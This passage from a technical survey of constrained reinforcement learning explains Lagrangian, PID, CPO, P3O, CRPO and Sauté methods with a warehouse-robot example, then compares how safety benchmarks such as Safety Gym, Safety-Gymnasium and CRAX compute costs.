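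Even with no duality gap, knowing the right multiplier is not enough to find the right policy, because at $\lambda = 6/55$ every mixture of the two routes scores the same. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that for this reason Lagrangian training does not in general converge to an optimal policy. They propose giving $\lambda$ to the policy as an input and continuing to update $\lambda$ after training. In the warehouse, a fast trip then raises $\lambda$ in proportion to 35 and a slow one lowers it in proportion to 20. If the robot takes whichever route is better at the current $\lambda$, the changes cancel out when 20 trips in 55 are fast, which is the optimal share. The robot reaches this share only over many trips, because at any one moment its policy is to take just one of the routes. Benchmarks normally score a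 policy without such updates, so the result can depend on when training stopped.

### PPO-Lagrangian

PPO, short for Proximal Policy Optimization, limits how far the policy moves between rounds of data collection. If $\rho$ is the new probability of a recorded action divided by the old one, PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big).$$

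With the common setting $\epsilon=0.2$, the objective stops improving once a good action has become 20% more probable or a bad one 20% less. PPO-Lagrangian adds a multiplier to this:

1. Run the current policy, for instance for 20 episodes of 1,000 steps, and average the episodic costs to get $\hat J_c$.
2. Update the multiplier: $\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta(\hat J_c-d)\big)$.
3. Combine the two advantages: $A=(A_r-\lambda A_c)/(1+\lambda)$.
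4. Take several PPO steps with this $A$, update both critics and start again.

Dividing by $1+\lambda$ keeps the update steps from growing with the multiplier $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ becomes very large, $A$ approaches $-A_c$ and the agent learns only to avoid cost.

The second step uses measured, undiscounted cost, as in the standard update given in *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026). PPO-Lagrangian therefore targets the same undiscounted limit that the benchmarks report, even though its critics discount future cost. The agent in *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) first set the multiplier from the cost critic's predictions instead, and errors in those predictions prevented it from learning a safe policy. Setting the multiplier from the actual cost of each training episode solved the problem.

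This procedure does not keep intermediate policies within the limit. PPO-Lagrangian enforces the limit at convergence, if it converges, and the multiplier $\lambda$ can take a long time to become large enough. *Lagrangian Methods*, in the documentation for the SafePO library of safe learning algorithms, gives a starting value of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.035. Many implementations pass the update through Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step. Under a steady violation, $\lambda$ then rises by about the learning rate per round, whether the policy is 5 or 500 over the limit. At that rate, reaching $\lambda=1$ takes about 29 rounds, or 580,000 environment steps at 20,000 steps per round.

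A higher starting value makes early training safer but, according to *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), may keep the agent from completing the task. A higher learning rate shortens the delay but can cause large oscillations.

### Why the multiplier overshoots

The multiplier $\lambda$ depends on the whole history of violations, so it keeps rising while cost is above the limit, even if cost is already falling fast. $\lambda$ is therefore at its highest when cost gets down to the limit of 25, and it pushes cost well below that. $\lambda$ then falls for as long as cost stays below the limit, and the cycle repeats.

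The warehouse shows the effect in its purest form. Suppose training changes the share $p$ of fast trips gradually, at a rate $a$ times the slope of the Lagrangian, while $\lambda$ changes at a rate $b$ times the excess cost:

$$\dot p=a\,(6-55\lambda),\qquad \dot\lambda=b\,(55p-20).$$

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

$$\ddot p=-55^2\,ab\,\Big(p-\tfrac{20}{55}\Big),$$

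which is the equation of a spring without friction. As long as $p$ and $\lambda$ stay within their allowed ranges, the share of fast trips swings around 36% forever.

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reports the same pattern in a Safety Gym task where a four-legged robot presses buttons. The multiplier lagged behind the cost by a quarter of a cycle, as it does in the equations above. Curvature in the reward and cost functions can damp the oscillations, but in the warehouse both functions are linear in $p$, so this damping is absent. The convergence proofs require updating the multiplier much more slowly than the policy, but Stooke and colleagues point out that many policies may then violate the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

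### PID control

Engineers know this behaviour from thermostats and cruise control. A controller that responds only to the accumulated error, called an integral controller, tends to overshoot. The standard remedy is a PID controller, which adds a proportional and a derivative term. Stooke and colleagues apply it to the multiplier:

$$\lambda_k=\big(K_P\,\Delta_k+K_I\,I_k+K_D\,\partial_k\big)_+,$$

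$$\Delta_k=\hat J_{c,k}-d,\qquad I_k=(I_{k-1}+\Delta_k)_+,\qquad \partial_k=(\hat J_{c,k}-\hat J_{c,k-1})_+.$$

The proportional term responds to the present violation and disappears as soon as cost returns to the limit. In the warehouse example, it adds a friction term, $-55^2aK_P\,\dot p$, to the spring equation. The integral term is the old multiplier. It is still needed to hold $\lambda$ at 6/55 at the solution, where the other two terms are zero. The derivative term raises $\lambda$ when cost is rising, even below the limit, and is zero when cost is falling. With $K_P=K_D=0$, the method is the ordinary Lagrangian one.

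In the button task, proportional control damped the oscillations at cost limits from 50 to 200, and derivative control removed the remaining overshoot. A faster integral term alone also suppressed the oscillations, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the return fell. With proportional control, the robot could keep learning its task in every round.

They also correct for reward scale, which affects every fixed setting. Multiplying all rewards in the warehouse by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged, but the right multiplier becomes 60/55, and a controller tuned for the old scale takes far longer to reach it. Rescaling the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient made training curves nearly identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

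Later evidence for PID control is weaker. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the plain update on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, at two cost limits each and with ten seeds. The plain update had the best feasible result in seven of the sixteen cases and PID in six. The plain update's average cost exceeded the limit in four cases, by less than 3 each time. PID's exceeded it in seven, once reaching 27.5 under a limit of 10. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also states that PID frequently fails to beat plain gradient ascent.

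However, Spoor and colleagues tested a controller with a nearly inactive proportional term. They set $K_P$ to 0.0001 and $K_D$ to zero, which they call the most common configuration in practice, whereas Stooke and colleagues used $K_P$ values of 0.25 and 1 in their main experiments. At 0.0001, the proportional term adds only 0.01 to $\lambda$ even when the cost is 100 above the limit. The comparison therefore evaluates a common default but provides little evidence about a well-tuned controller.

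### How much depends on the multiplier

Spoor and colleagues also trained policies with the multiplier $\lambda$ held fixed, using 25 values between 0.1 and 10. Return and cost mostly fell as $\lambda$ rose, but the shape of the curves and the $\lambda$ at which cost crossed 25 differed between tasks. In a task where the robot circles inside a boundary, lowering the allowed cost below about 20 greatly reduced return, while raising it above 20 increased return only slightly. In the button task, return changed at a fairly constant rate across the whole range.

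A constant rate is awkward for a fixed multiplier. The warehouse also has a constant rate, and its cost jumps from 60 to 5 as $\lambda$ passes 6/55. No jump this abrupt occurred in the experiments, but results varied widely between seeds. In the circle task, the $\lambda$ chosen for a limit of 25 produced an average cost of 4.8. For a simulated ant with the same limit on speeding, the chosen $\lambda$ produced an average return of −2,602 with a standard deviation of 6,697, while both adaptive methods earned more than 3,300.

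Spoor and colleagues conclude that a method needs testing at several cost limits, because the best update rule changed with the limit even within one task. They also ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than they need, since a method that meets the limit on average may still violate it in individual runs.

### Correcting a violation without waiting for the multiplier

Several recent methods keep the multiplier and add a term that acts at once. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, write $g(\theta)$ for the estimated excess of cost over the limit when the policy network has weights $\theta$. The smallest change in the weights that removes the excess, if $g$ is roughly linear nearby, has length $g/\lVert\nabla g\rVert$. Where cost changes steeply with the weights, a short step is enough, and where it is flat the step must be longer. CSPO builds this into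 the training objective, and the effect is the same as using the multiplier

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}}=\lambda+\frac{\alpha\,[g(\theta)]_+}{\lVert\nabla g(\theta_k)\rVert^2+\epsilon},$$

where $\alpha$ is the fraction of the violation to remove in one go and $\epsilon$ is here a small constant that prevents division by zero.

In the warehouse, a robot that always drives fast has $g=35$, and the gradient with respect to $p$ is 55. With $\alpha=1$, the correction lowers $p$ by $35/55$, from 1 to exactly $20/55$. A neural network is not linear and the estimates are noisy, so in practice a smaller $\alpha$ avoids overcorrecting. The extra term is zero once the policy is feasible, so CSPO and the original problem have the same solutions. Belouadah and colleagues report that, in navigation and locomotion tasks, CSPO recovers from violations faster than earlier Lagrangian and penalty methods and achieves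 higher return within the limit.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues use a related quadratic penalty for constraints that apply at every state. Each state then needs its own multiplier, which a neural network supplies. Oscillation is worse in this setting because an overshoot at one state spreads to neighbouring states. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) takes a third approach, again from control theory, by adding a component that estimates disturbances to the cost and compensates for them. The ordinary and PID updates are special cases of its rule.

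### CPO

Constrained Policy Optimization, or CPO, tries to keep every policy in the training sequence feasible. Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes it as the first algorithm for constrained deep reinforcement learning with a guarantee of near-satisfaction at each iteration. It relies on an exact identity for the change in discounted cost between an old policy $\pi$ and a new one $\pi'$:

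$$J_c(\pi')-J_c(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb E_{s\sim\pi',\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_c^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

The right-hand side averages over states that the new policy visits, but no data from the new policy exist yet, so CPO uses the states that the old policy visited. This is accurate only if the two policies are similar. CPO therefore keeps the new policy within a *trust region* around the old one, with distance defined by the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

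With approximations that make it solvable for a large network, the step from weights $\theta_k$ is

$$\max_{\theta}\; g^\top(\theta-\theta_k)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \hat J_c-d+b^\top(\theta-\theta_k)\le 0,\qquad \tfrac12(\theta-\theta_k)^\top H(\theta-\theta_k)\le\delta.$$

Here $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of return and cost, $H$ describes how the KL divergence grows with distance, and $\delta$ is the size of the trust region. A line search then shortens the step until the estimates for the actual network also satisfy the conditions.

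Suppose the trust region in the warehouse lets $p$ change by at most 0.05 per step. At $p=0.34$ the cost is 23.7, and the step raises $p$ only to 0.364, where the cost reaches the limit of 25. At $p=0.5$ the cost is 32.5, and no single step can bring it down to 25. CPO then takes a recovery step, which lowers cost without regard to reward, and the cost falls to 29.75. A second recovery step lowers it to 27, close enough for the next step to reach the limit.

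The guarantee is looser than it sounds. In theory, the discounted cost of the new policy is at most

$$d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\varepsilon_c$ is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy has in any state. With the typical values $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the second term is $1{,}400\,\varepsilon_c$. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost can never exceed 100 anyway, so the bound is uninformative once $\varepsilon_c$ passes about 0.07.

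Even that bound assumes an exact solution of the original trust-region problem. The practical version uses linear approximations for return and cost and a quadratic one for the KL divergence. It also averages cost over only a few dozen episodes and estimates advantages with an imperfect critic. Each of these can produce a policy that exceeds the limit when the calculation puts it just inside. *GUARD* (2023), another benchmark, found that CPO and related algorithms tended to sacrifice safety to keep reward close to unconstrained levels, particularly for robots with many joints. Achiam writes that Safety Gym revealed the limits of CPO and led to the work on PID Lagrangian methods.

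### FOCOPS

The matrix $H$ makes each CPO step expensive. Zhang, Vuong and Ross proposed First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space (FOCOPS) in 2020 to avoid it. The method first asks which action probabilities would be best if the policy could be anything at all near the old one. The answer has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_k(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{A_r(s,a)-\lambda A_c(s,a)}{\beta}\Big).$$

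The temperature $\beta$ controls how far the new probabilities move from the old. FOCOPS then trains the network to match $\pi^*$ with ordinary gradient steps, skipping states where the network's probabilities have already moved too far from the old ones.

In the warehouse, each round multiplies the odds of a fast trip by $\exp((6-55\lambda)/\beta)$. At $\lambda=6/55$ this factor is 1, so the policy does not change.

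An exact solution would derive both $\beta$ and $\lambda$ from the limit and the size of the trust region. FOCOPS instead fixes $\beta$ in advance and adjusts $\lambda$ once per round from measured cost, much as PPO-Lagrangian does, up to a cap. It therefore has the same delay as the Lagrangian methods. It enforces the limit exactly only at convergence, and only if the cap is no lower than the value of $\lambda$ needed to meet the limit.

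### P3O

Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization (P3O) has no adjustable multiplier. It maximises

$$\hat J_r(\theta)-\kappa\,\max\big(0,\;\hat J_c(\theta)-d\big),$$

where both terms are PPO-style estimates for the new policy and $\kappa$ is a fixed weight. An ordinary penalty charges for every unit of cost, and this one charges only for an average above the limit. In the warehouse the difference is decisive. For any $\kappa$ above 6/55, reward rises with $p$ up to 20/55, and beyond that point the penalty outweighs the gain. The best feasible mixture is then the only maximum. No fixed weight on the whole cost can achieve this.

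Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, state the general condition that $\kappa$ must be at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier. Nobody knows this multiplier beforehand, and they acknowledge that it is intractable to estimate. They found that $\kappa=5$ worked well on all six of their tasks. But if the warehouse rewards were 100 times as large, the multiplier would be 10.9, and with $\kappa=5$ the robot would always drive fast unless the code rescaled the rewards.

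The limit applies at every update, so with a very large $\kappa$, cost goes abruptly from having no effect on the training signal to dominating it when the estimated cost exceeds the limit. If the estimate is noisy, a policy near the limit can alternate between these two training signals. Belouadah and colleagues say that a badly chosen penalty usually leads to excessive caution or persistent violations.

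### CRPO

Constraint-Rectified Policy Optimization (CRPO), from 2021, works entirely by switching between steps that raise reward and steps that lower cost. In each round it estimates the average cost. If the estimate is at most the limit $d$ plus a small tolerance, it takes a reward step and ignores cost; otherwise it takes a cost step and ignores reward.

With steps of 0.05 and no tolerance, the warehouse robot at $p=0.35$ has a cost of 24.25, which is below the limit, so CRPO raises $p$ to 0.40. This raises the cost to 27, which is above the limit, so the next step lowers $p$ to 0.35 again. CRPO has no Lagrange multiplier to tune and carries over no history from earlier steps, so it reacts to a violation immediately, but the policy keeps crossing the limit. The convergence theorem therefore applies to a policy drawn at random from those that passed the cost test. A benchmark that scores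 the last policy may measure a cost above or below the limit.

A policy that starts far above the limit can also go through many cost steps in a row, during which it learns nothing about its task. It might learn to stand still, which incurs no cost in many tasks but is a poor starting point for learning to reach goals.

### Sauté RL

Sauté RL, from 2022, changes the environment and leaves the learning algorithm alone. It gives the policy one more input, the remaining budget $z$, which starts at $d$. It also replaces the reward once the budget has run out:

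$$z_{t+1}=z_t-c_t,\qquad \tilde r_t=\begin{cases}r_t & \text{if } z_t\ge 0,\\ -n & \text{if } z_t<0.\end{cases}$$

Any standard algorithm, such as PPO, can then train on $\tilde r$. As the penalty $n$ grows, the best policy keeps every episode within budget with probability 1. The original version discounts the cost, so it divides the budget by $\gamma$ at each step. This inflates the budget, which Moghimi and Ávila Pires found harmful.

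The penalty has to be large enough to make the slow warehouse route better than the fast one. If reward and cost accumulate evenly over 1,000 steps, a fast trip reaches the cost limit around step 417, after earning a reward of 4.2. A whole slow trip earns less than that, so the slow route is better only because of the penalty on the fast trip's remaining steps.

OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, a page of results from another open-source library, shows how far a trained agent can be from the theory. In the Point Goal task with a budget of 25, the PPO version of Sauté had an average cost of 20.0 with a standard deviation of 21.9, a spread so large that some results must have exceeded 25. Its return was only 7.1, compared with 25.4 for unconstrained PPO, probably because an untrained robot soon runs out of budget and then learns nothing about reaching goals from the constant penalty.

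A cruder variant ends the episode when the accumulated cost reaches the limit. On the harder OmniSafe tasks, its average cost is often exactly 25.00 with no spread, because the agent reached the limit in every episode. Its episodes in those tasks were also shorter than the other methods'.

### Costs that the critic underestimates

Most of the methods above rely on a cost critic to identify dangerous actions. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) shows that these critics tend to underestimate future cost. Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 10, and the critic's estimate of each is independently off by +2 or −2 with equal probability. If the agent chooses the action with the lower estimate, that estimate will be 8 three times in four and 12 otherwise, for an average of 9. Because the critic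 learns from its own estimates for later states, the error spreads to earlier ones.

Gao and colleagues compared the critics' cost estimates for CPO and PID Lagrangian with the true average costs over 1,000 episodes. The estimates were too low throughout training in the environments they tested. Underestimation can make a high-cost region look safe, so the policy can learn to enter it for the reward.

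The effect of errors in the cost critic depends on where an algorithm uses it. PPO-Lagrangian sets the multiplier from measured cost, so $\lambda$ keeps rising until the actual average cost comes down. A critic that is wrong about particular states can still cause the algorithm to penalize the wrong actions. If the algorithm set the multiplier from the critic's estimates, as in the first version of the pixel-based agent, it could fail to detect that the policy violates the cost limit.

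MICE, the remedy proposed by Gao and colleagues, stores recently visited unsafe states in a memory. When the agent is in a state that resembles stored ones, MICE adds an extra cost to the critic's learning target. It raises the weight of this extra cost if the critic's estimates have been too low and lowers it if they have been too high. The critic may overestimate cost near known hazards as a result, which Gao and colleagues consider useful because it discourages the agent from going back. They report far fewer violations during training, with returns comparable to those of existing methods.

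### Why the tables include methods without a limit

Results tables usually include plain PPO because it shows whether the limit is binding. In OmniSafe's results, PPO had an average cost of 55.7 in the Point Goal task, so meeting a limit of 25 required a change in behaviour. PPO's return of 25.4 also shows roughly how much reward is available. PPO-Lagrangian earned 13.0 at a cost of 25.8, and readers could not judge that return without PPO's for comparison. PPO's return is not a true upper bound, however, because its training can also get stuck.

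Comparing a constrained method with PPO that subtracts a weighted cost from reward shows whether adjusting the weight during training helps. Apart from the scaling of the steps, this baseline is PPO-Lagrangian with a fixed multiplier. If a constrained method cannot beat it, the method's added complexity brings no benefit. A single arbitrary weight is easy to beat, so the difficulty of the test depends on how the weight is chosen. To make the baseline as strong as possible, Spoor and colleagues selected the multiplier from 25 values separately for each task and limit. It still had the best feasible result in only two of the sixteen cases, and the search took 250 training runs per task.

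## How benchmark environments generate costs

The algorithms receive a numerical cost at each time step, which simulator code computes in a benchmark. The designers decide which events incur a cost, how large it is and whether it is higher for worse accidents. The same cost limit, such as 25, can therefore allow very different behaviour in two suites, or in two tasks of the same suite.

### The parts of Safety Gym

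Ray and colleagues designed Safety Gym on top of MuJoCo, a program that simulates the physics of moving bodies. Users make an environment by combining a robot, a task and any number of unsafe elements.

The kit comes with three robots. Point is the simple robot from the hazard example. Car has two wheels with separate motors, so the policy has to coordinate them even to drive straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each and has to learn to walk before it can reach anything. Ray and colleagues shaped its body so that random actions should keep it upright and move it a little, which gives the policy some movement to learn from early in training.

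There are also three tasks. In Goal, the robot drives to a series of marked circles. In Button, it presses the highlighted button among several fixed ones. In Push, it pushes a box into a marked circle. After each success, the environment picks a new target and keeps the rest of the layout unchanged.

Five kinds of element can produce a cost:

| Element | Physical behaviour | The robot incurs a cost when it | Tasks |
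|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A circle on the floor that does not obstruct the robot | Enters the circle | Goal, Button, Push |
| Vase | A small block that moves when hit | Touches or moves it | Goal |
| Pillar | A rigid, fixed obstacle | Touches it | Push |
| Button | A fixed object that may become the next target | Presses the wrong one | Button |
| Gremlin | An object that moves around by itself | Touches it | Button |

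Every pairing of robot and task comes at three levels. Level 0 has no unsafe elements and is useful for checking that an algorithm can learn the task at all. Level 1 has some unsafe elements and level 2 has many, and these two levels together provide 18 constrained environments. The name PointGoal1, for example, means the Point robot, the Goal task and level 1.

The layout changes with every episode, so a robot can't succeed by memorising one safe path. Ray and colleagues thought earlier benchmarks, such as the Atari games, required too little of this kind of generalisation. They describe the elements as inspired by practical robotics problems, not as exact simulations of them.

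### One time step of PointGoal1

A time step starts with the robot's sensor readings. An accelerometer, a speed sensor, a gyroscope and a magnetometer supply three numbers each. The robot also has a simplified lidar. By default, Safety Gym divides the directions around the robot into bins, loops over all objects of one kind and fills in a value for each bin, whereas a real lidar measures distances with laser pulses. Goals and hazards have separate sets of bins, so the policy does not have to infer which kind of object a reading comes from.

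From these readings the policy computes a setting between −1 and 1 for each motor, and MuJoCo moves the robot.

The reward combines the bonuses for progress towards the goal and for reaching it. Tomilin and colleagues write the CRAX version as

$$r_t=\alpha\,(\ell_{t-1}-\ell_t)+\beta\,n_t,$$

where $\ell_t$ is the distance to the goal, $n_t$ is the number of goals reached on this step, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fixed weights. If the robot moves from 2.00 to 1.98 metres away and $\alpha=1$, it earns 0.02. Over a whole trip to one goal, the progress bonus adds up to $\alpha$ times the starting distance minus the final distance, whichever route the robot takes. Driving around a hazard therefore loses none of this bonus. The detour reduces the return only because it takes time, which leaves fewer steps for reaching further goals.

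In PointGoal1, the cost is 1 if the robot is currently inside a hazard and 0 otherwise. The environment also contains one vase, but hitting it adds no cost at this level. Similarly, Ray and colleagues put a pillar in the first level of Push that the robot can hit without incurring a cost.

Finally, the environment returns the new sensor readings, the reward, a flag for the end of the episode and a dictionary of extra information. This is the standard format of Gym, OpenAI's general interface for reinforcement learning. Safety Gym puts the costs in the dictionary, which ordinary PPO code does not read, so that code runs unchanged and trains the agent to maximize reward without regard to the hazards.

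### Consequences of a 0-or-1 cost

The dictionary also contains an aggregate cost, which can be either the sum of the separate costs or 1 whenever any of them is above zero. Ray and colleagues used the second option in their experiments. Under that option, a robot in PointGoal2, where vases do count, adds no extra cost by hitting a vase on a step when it is already inside a hazard. Running into a gremlin also produces the same cost as driving over the edge of a hazard.

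The cost also measures how long contact lasts, not how hard it is. A robot that crashes into a pillar and bounces off after one step incurs a cost of 1, and one that leans gently against the pillar for 30 steps incurs 30. Likewise, a robot that crosses a hazard at twice the speed spends half as many steps inside and incurs half the cost. For a fragile vase or a moving gremlin, an engineer would probably want a brief, hard collision to incur a higher cost than long, gentle contact.

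In its favour, a 0-or-1 cost gives an episodic total that is easy to interpret, and it leaves the designer no weights to choose.

### What Safety-Gymnasium changed

Safety Gym communicated with its physics engine, MuJoCo, through a Python package called mujoco-py. According to *Safety-Gymnasium*, updates and support for that package stopped after 2021, and Safety Gym had become cumbersome to install. Safety-Gymnasium, from a group at Peking University, calls MuJoCo directly and installs with one command. It was still in use in 2026, when Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained agents on its tasks and Tomilin and colleagues ran it alongside their own suite.

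Safety-Gymnasium keeps the three robots and three tasks of Safety Gym and adds two robots, a racing car with realistic steering and a four-legged Ant. It also adjusts Point and Car to reduce excessive shaking, so scores from the two suites are not strictly comparable, even on tasks with the same name.

The velocity tasks are the largest change in the kind of cost. Simulated bodies such as Ant, HalfCheetah and Humanoid earn reward for running forwards, and the cost is

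$$c_t=\mathbf 1\{v_t>v_{\max}\},$$

where $v_t$ is the speed and $v_{\max}$ is a fixed speed limit for that body. There are no obstacles to find and the layout does not vary. Reward and cost both depend on speed, so a good policy runs just below the limit on nearly every step. Without a constraint, PPO trained on the Ant task broke the speed limit on about 944 steps per episode. In the navigation tasks, by contrast, the cost depends on where the hazards happen to be.

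In the Circle task, the agent earns reward for moving quickly around a circle, but walls cut off the sides of that circle. The reward and cost are

$$r_t=\frac{v_t^{\top}[-y_t,\,x_t]}{1+\big|\lVert(x_t,y_t)\rVert-R\big|},\qquad c_t=\mathbf 1\{|x_t|>x_{\lim}\},$$

where $(x_t,y_t)$ is the agent's position, $v_t$ is here its velocity as a vector, $R$ is the radius of the circle and $x_{\lim}$ is the position of the walls. The numerator rewards motion around the centre, and the denominator reduces the reward away from the target radius. The unconstrained optimum is to go all the way round. With the constraint, the best path follows the parts of the circle between the walls.

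The multi-agent tasks divide one body among several learners. For example, two agents can control two of the Ant's legs each, or four agents can control one leg each. The agents share a single reward, but in the formal problem each has its own costs and limits.

In another group of tasks, a pair of robotic hands, simulated on a graphics processor (GPU), throws and catches a ball. The cost is there to protect the hands themselves. One joint of the forefinger can bend 20 degrees either way, and the environment returns a cost of 1 on each step when it bends more than 10 degrees in either direction. A harder version restricts three joints, but the cost is still at most 1 per step, however many are out of range.

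The vision tasks replace the sensor readings with camera images, with or without depth. They include a construction site, where the robot has to avoid restricted areas and fuel drums, and a race track bordered by grass. An agent in these tasks first has to learn to recognize hazards in the images, whereas the lidar bins in Safety Gym already identify them.

### Graded costs in CRAX

CRAX appeared in June 2026 with eight tasks. Goal, Push, Circle and Velocity derive from Safety-Gymnasium, and Tomilin and colleagues added the other four. In Height, a humanoid has to walk under a low ceiling, and in Pathway, a two-legged walker has to step between hazards. In Lift, a six-legged spider has to walk with some feet off the ground, and in Reach, a robot arm has to reach a target without passing over hazards.

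Several of these tasks use a graded cost. For the round hazards in Goal and Push it is

$$c_t=w\sum_i\max\Big(0,\;1-\frac{\ell_i}{r_i}\Big),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the robot's distance from the centre of hazard $i$, $r_i$ is the hazard's radius and $w$ is a weight. The cost is zero at the edge and $w$ at the centre, and overlapping hazards add up. Pathway squares the same expression and applies it to the walker's feet, so a foot that touches the edge of a zone costs very little.

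To see how much the form matters, suppose a robot needs 20 steps to cross a hazard through its centre at a constant speed. With $w=1$, three paths through the same hazard would cost:

| Path | 0-or-1 cost | Graded cost | Squared graded cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the centre | 20 | 10 | 6.7 |
| Halfway between centre and edge | 17 | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| Just inside the edge, at 90% of the radius | 8.7 | 0.6 | 0.05 |

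Under a cost limit of 25, the robot could cut across the edge of a hazard about three times per episode with the 0-or-1 cost, and more than 40 times with the graded one. The graded cost's leniency is reasonable if the hazard represents deep water or heat, which is less dangerous at the edge than in the middle. The 0-or-1 cost better describes the danger at the edge of a cliff.

A graded cost should also be easier to learn from. A robot in the middle of a hazard incurs less cost as soon as it starts to move outwards. With a 0-or-1 cost, its next few steps each cost 1 whichever way it moves, so the cost critic has to learn which directions lead out sooner. However, the weight $w$ becomes part of the safety requirement, because doubling it has the same effect as halving the limit.

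CRAX computes costs differently in other tasks. In Height, the cost is proportional to how far the humanoid's centre of mass rises above the ceiling. Velocity multiplies a 0-or-1 indicator by a weight, with a graded version as an option. Lift counts how many of the feet that must stay off the floor are touching it, and Reach counts how many hazards the arm overlaps. Some tasks combine several forms. The third level of Goal adds together a graded cost for round hazards, a constant cost for square ones, and a cost for contact with solid obstacles.

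The difficulty level changes one main setting per task. In Height, the ceiling drops from 1.30 to 1.15 and then 1.00 metres, and in Push, the target starts to move. In Lift, the number of forbidden feet rises from two to three and then four. This makes the gait harder and also changes the scale of the cost, which counts the forbidden feet on the floor. A step with every foot on the floor therefore incurs twice as much cost at the third level as at the first.

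For most of the legged robots, an episode ends early if the robot falls, and no further cost accrues. A robot that falls early can therefore incur less cost than one that keeps walking. Pathway reduces this advantage by adding a separate cost for falling.

### Simulation speed

Most safety suites simulate robots on CPUs, even when the neural networks run on a GPU. CRAX runs both the simulation and the networks on the GPU, using a version of MuJoCo called MJX, and simulates thousands of robots in parallel.

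Tomilin and colleagues compared the speed of CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium on the same machine, using Point Goal and the Ant and Humanoid velocity tasks. Safety-Gymnasium was faster with only a few environments in parallel, but its speed levelled off at 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second, and the machine ran out of memory beyond 256 environments. CRAX reached about 340,000 steps per second on the Humanoid task and about a million on the other two, which is 25 to 180 times Safety-Gymnasium's peak.

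Each training run in the CRAX experiments takes 500 million steps. Simulation alone would take about seven hours at 20,000 steps per second and about eight minutes at a million. The full set of experiments took two weeks on one GPU, and Tomilin and colleagues estimate that it would have taken close to a year with Safety-Gymnasium. The speedup is smaller for algorithms that learn from stored past steps, such as SAC, which ran at 206,000 steps per second on the Reach task, compared with 621,000 for PPO.

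The speed also influenced the design of the tasks. Ray and colleagues trained Point and Car for 10 million steps, compared with 500 million in CRAX. Tomilin and colleagues made their navigation tasks harder to suit the longer training, with denser hazards of mixed shapes inside a walled arena, and they warn that scores are not comparable with published Safety-Gymnasium results. Such long training is a poor model of learning on a physical robot because, at the time steps CRAX uses, it amounts to 46 days of continuous driving for Point and more than nine months of walking for Ant.

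To check whether the faster simulator also had different physics, Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian on the Ant velocity task in both suites, with the same speed limit of 2.62 metres per second, ten seeds and 2 million steps. In both, the return approached 3,000 and the cost oscillated around 25. Training in CRAX plateaued after about 1 million steps, compared with 1.9 million in the other suite, and exceeded the cost limit by less. The suites resolve contacts differently and the PPO programs also differed, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The result is reassuring for one task without obstacles, but it provides little evidence about tasks with many collisions, where MJX still lacks some of the contact types that ordinary MuJoCo supports.

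### Suites built for other purposes

Gronauer (2022) built *Bullet-Safety-Gym* to avoid the licence for MuJoCo, which was proprietary at the time. The suite uses the free PyBullet engine to rebuild tasks from several earlier papers. Before the report came out, MuJoCo's new owner, DeepMind, announced that it would release the code, and Gronauer acknowledges that this removed the original motivation. The suite has four bodies (a ball, a car, a drone and an ant) and four tasks, which make 16 environments.

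The Gather task in Gronauer's benchmark has a different kind of cost from those in Safety Gym. The agent collects apples and incurs a cost only when it touches a bomb, so the episodic cost is the number of bombs it touches, which is zero or one in most episodes. In the Run task, the agent incurs costs for leaving a lane and for speeding, and both are added to the same total. Gronauer judges safety only at the end of training because he was mainly interested in policies that are trained in simulation and then moved to a physical robot.

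The design of safe-control-gym, also from 2022, starts from control engineering. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics*, a thesis about the suite, describes algorithms ranging from classical control to reinforcement learning and tests reinforcement learning methods on robustness and transfer as well as constraint satisfaction. Users of the suite can specify constraints and then disturb the robot's inputs, its state or its inertial properties, such as its mass. They can then test whether a drone that stayed within its limits in training still does so with a heavier load, which the total cost from undisturbed episodes does not measure. The systems are simple, mainly a cart that balances a pole and a quadrotor that moves in one or two dimensions. Engineers can write down these systems' equations of motion, which many control methods need.

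GUARD extends Safety Gym with robots that are harder to control and hazards that are more active. *GUARD* criticises the older suite for its simple contact physics and its lack of drones and robot arms. The new suite adds eight robots, including both of these types, and replaces the box in the Push task with a ball that can roll away. In two new tasks, the robot chases moving targets or keeps them out of a protected area. The new hazards include floating spheres and "ghosts", which move slowly towards the robot. Ghosts and ordinary hazards have the same cost rule. An unconstrained agent still incurred a higher cost with eight ghosts than with eight hazards, whichever robot it controlled, so the way dangerous objects move can matter as much as the cost formula.

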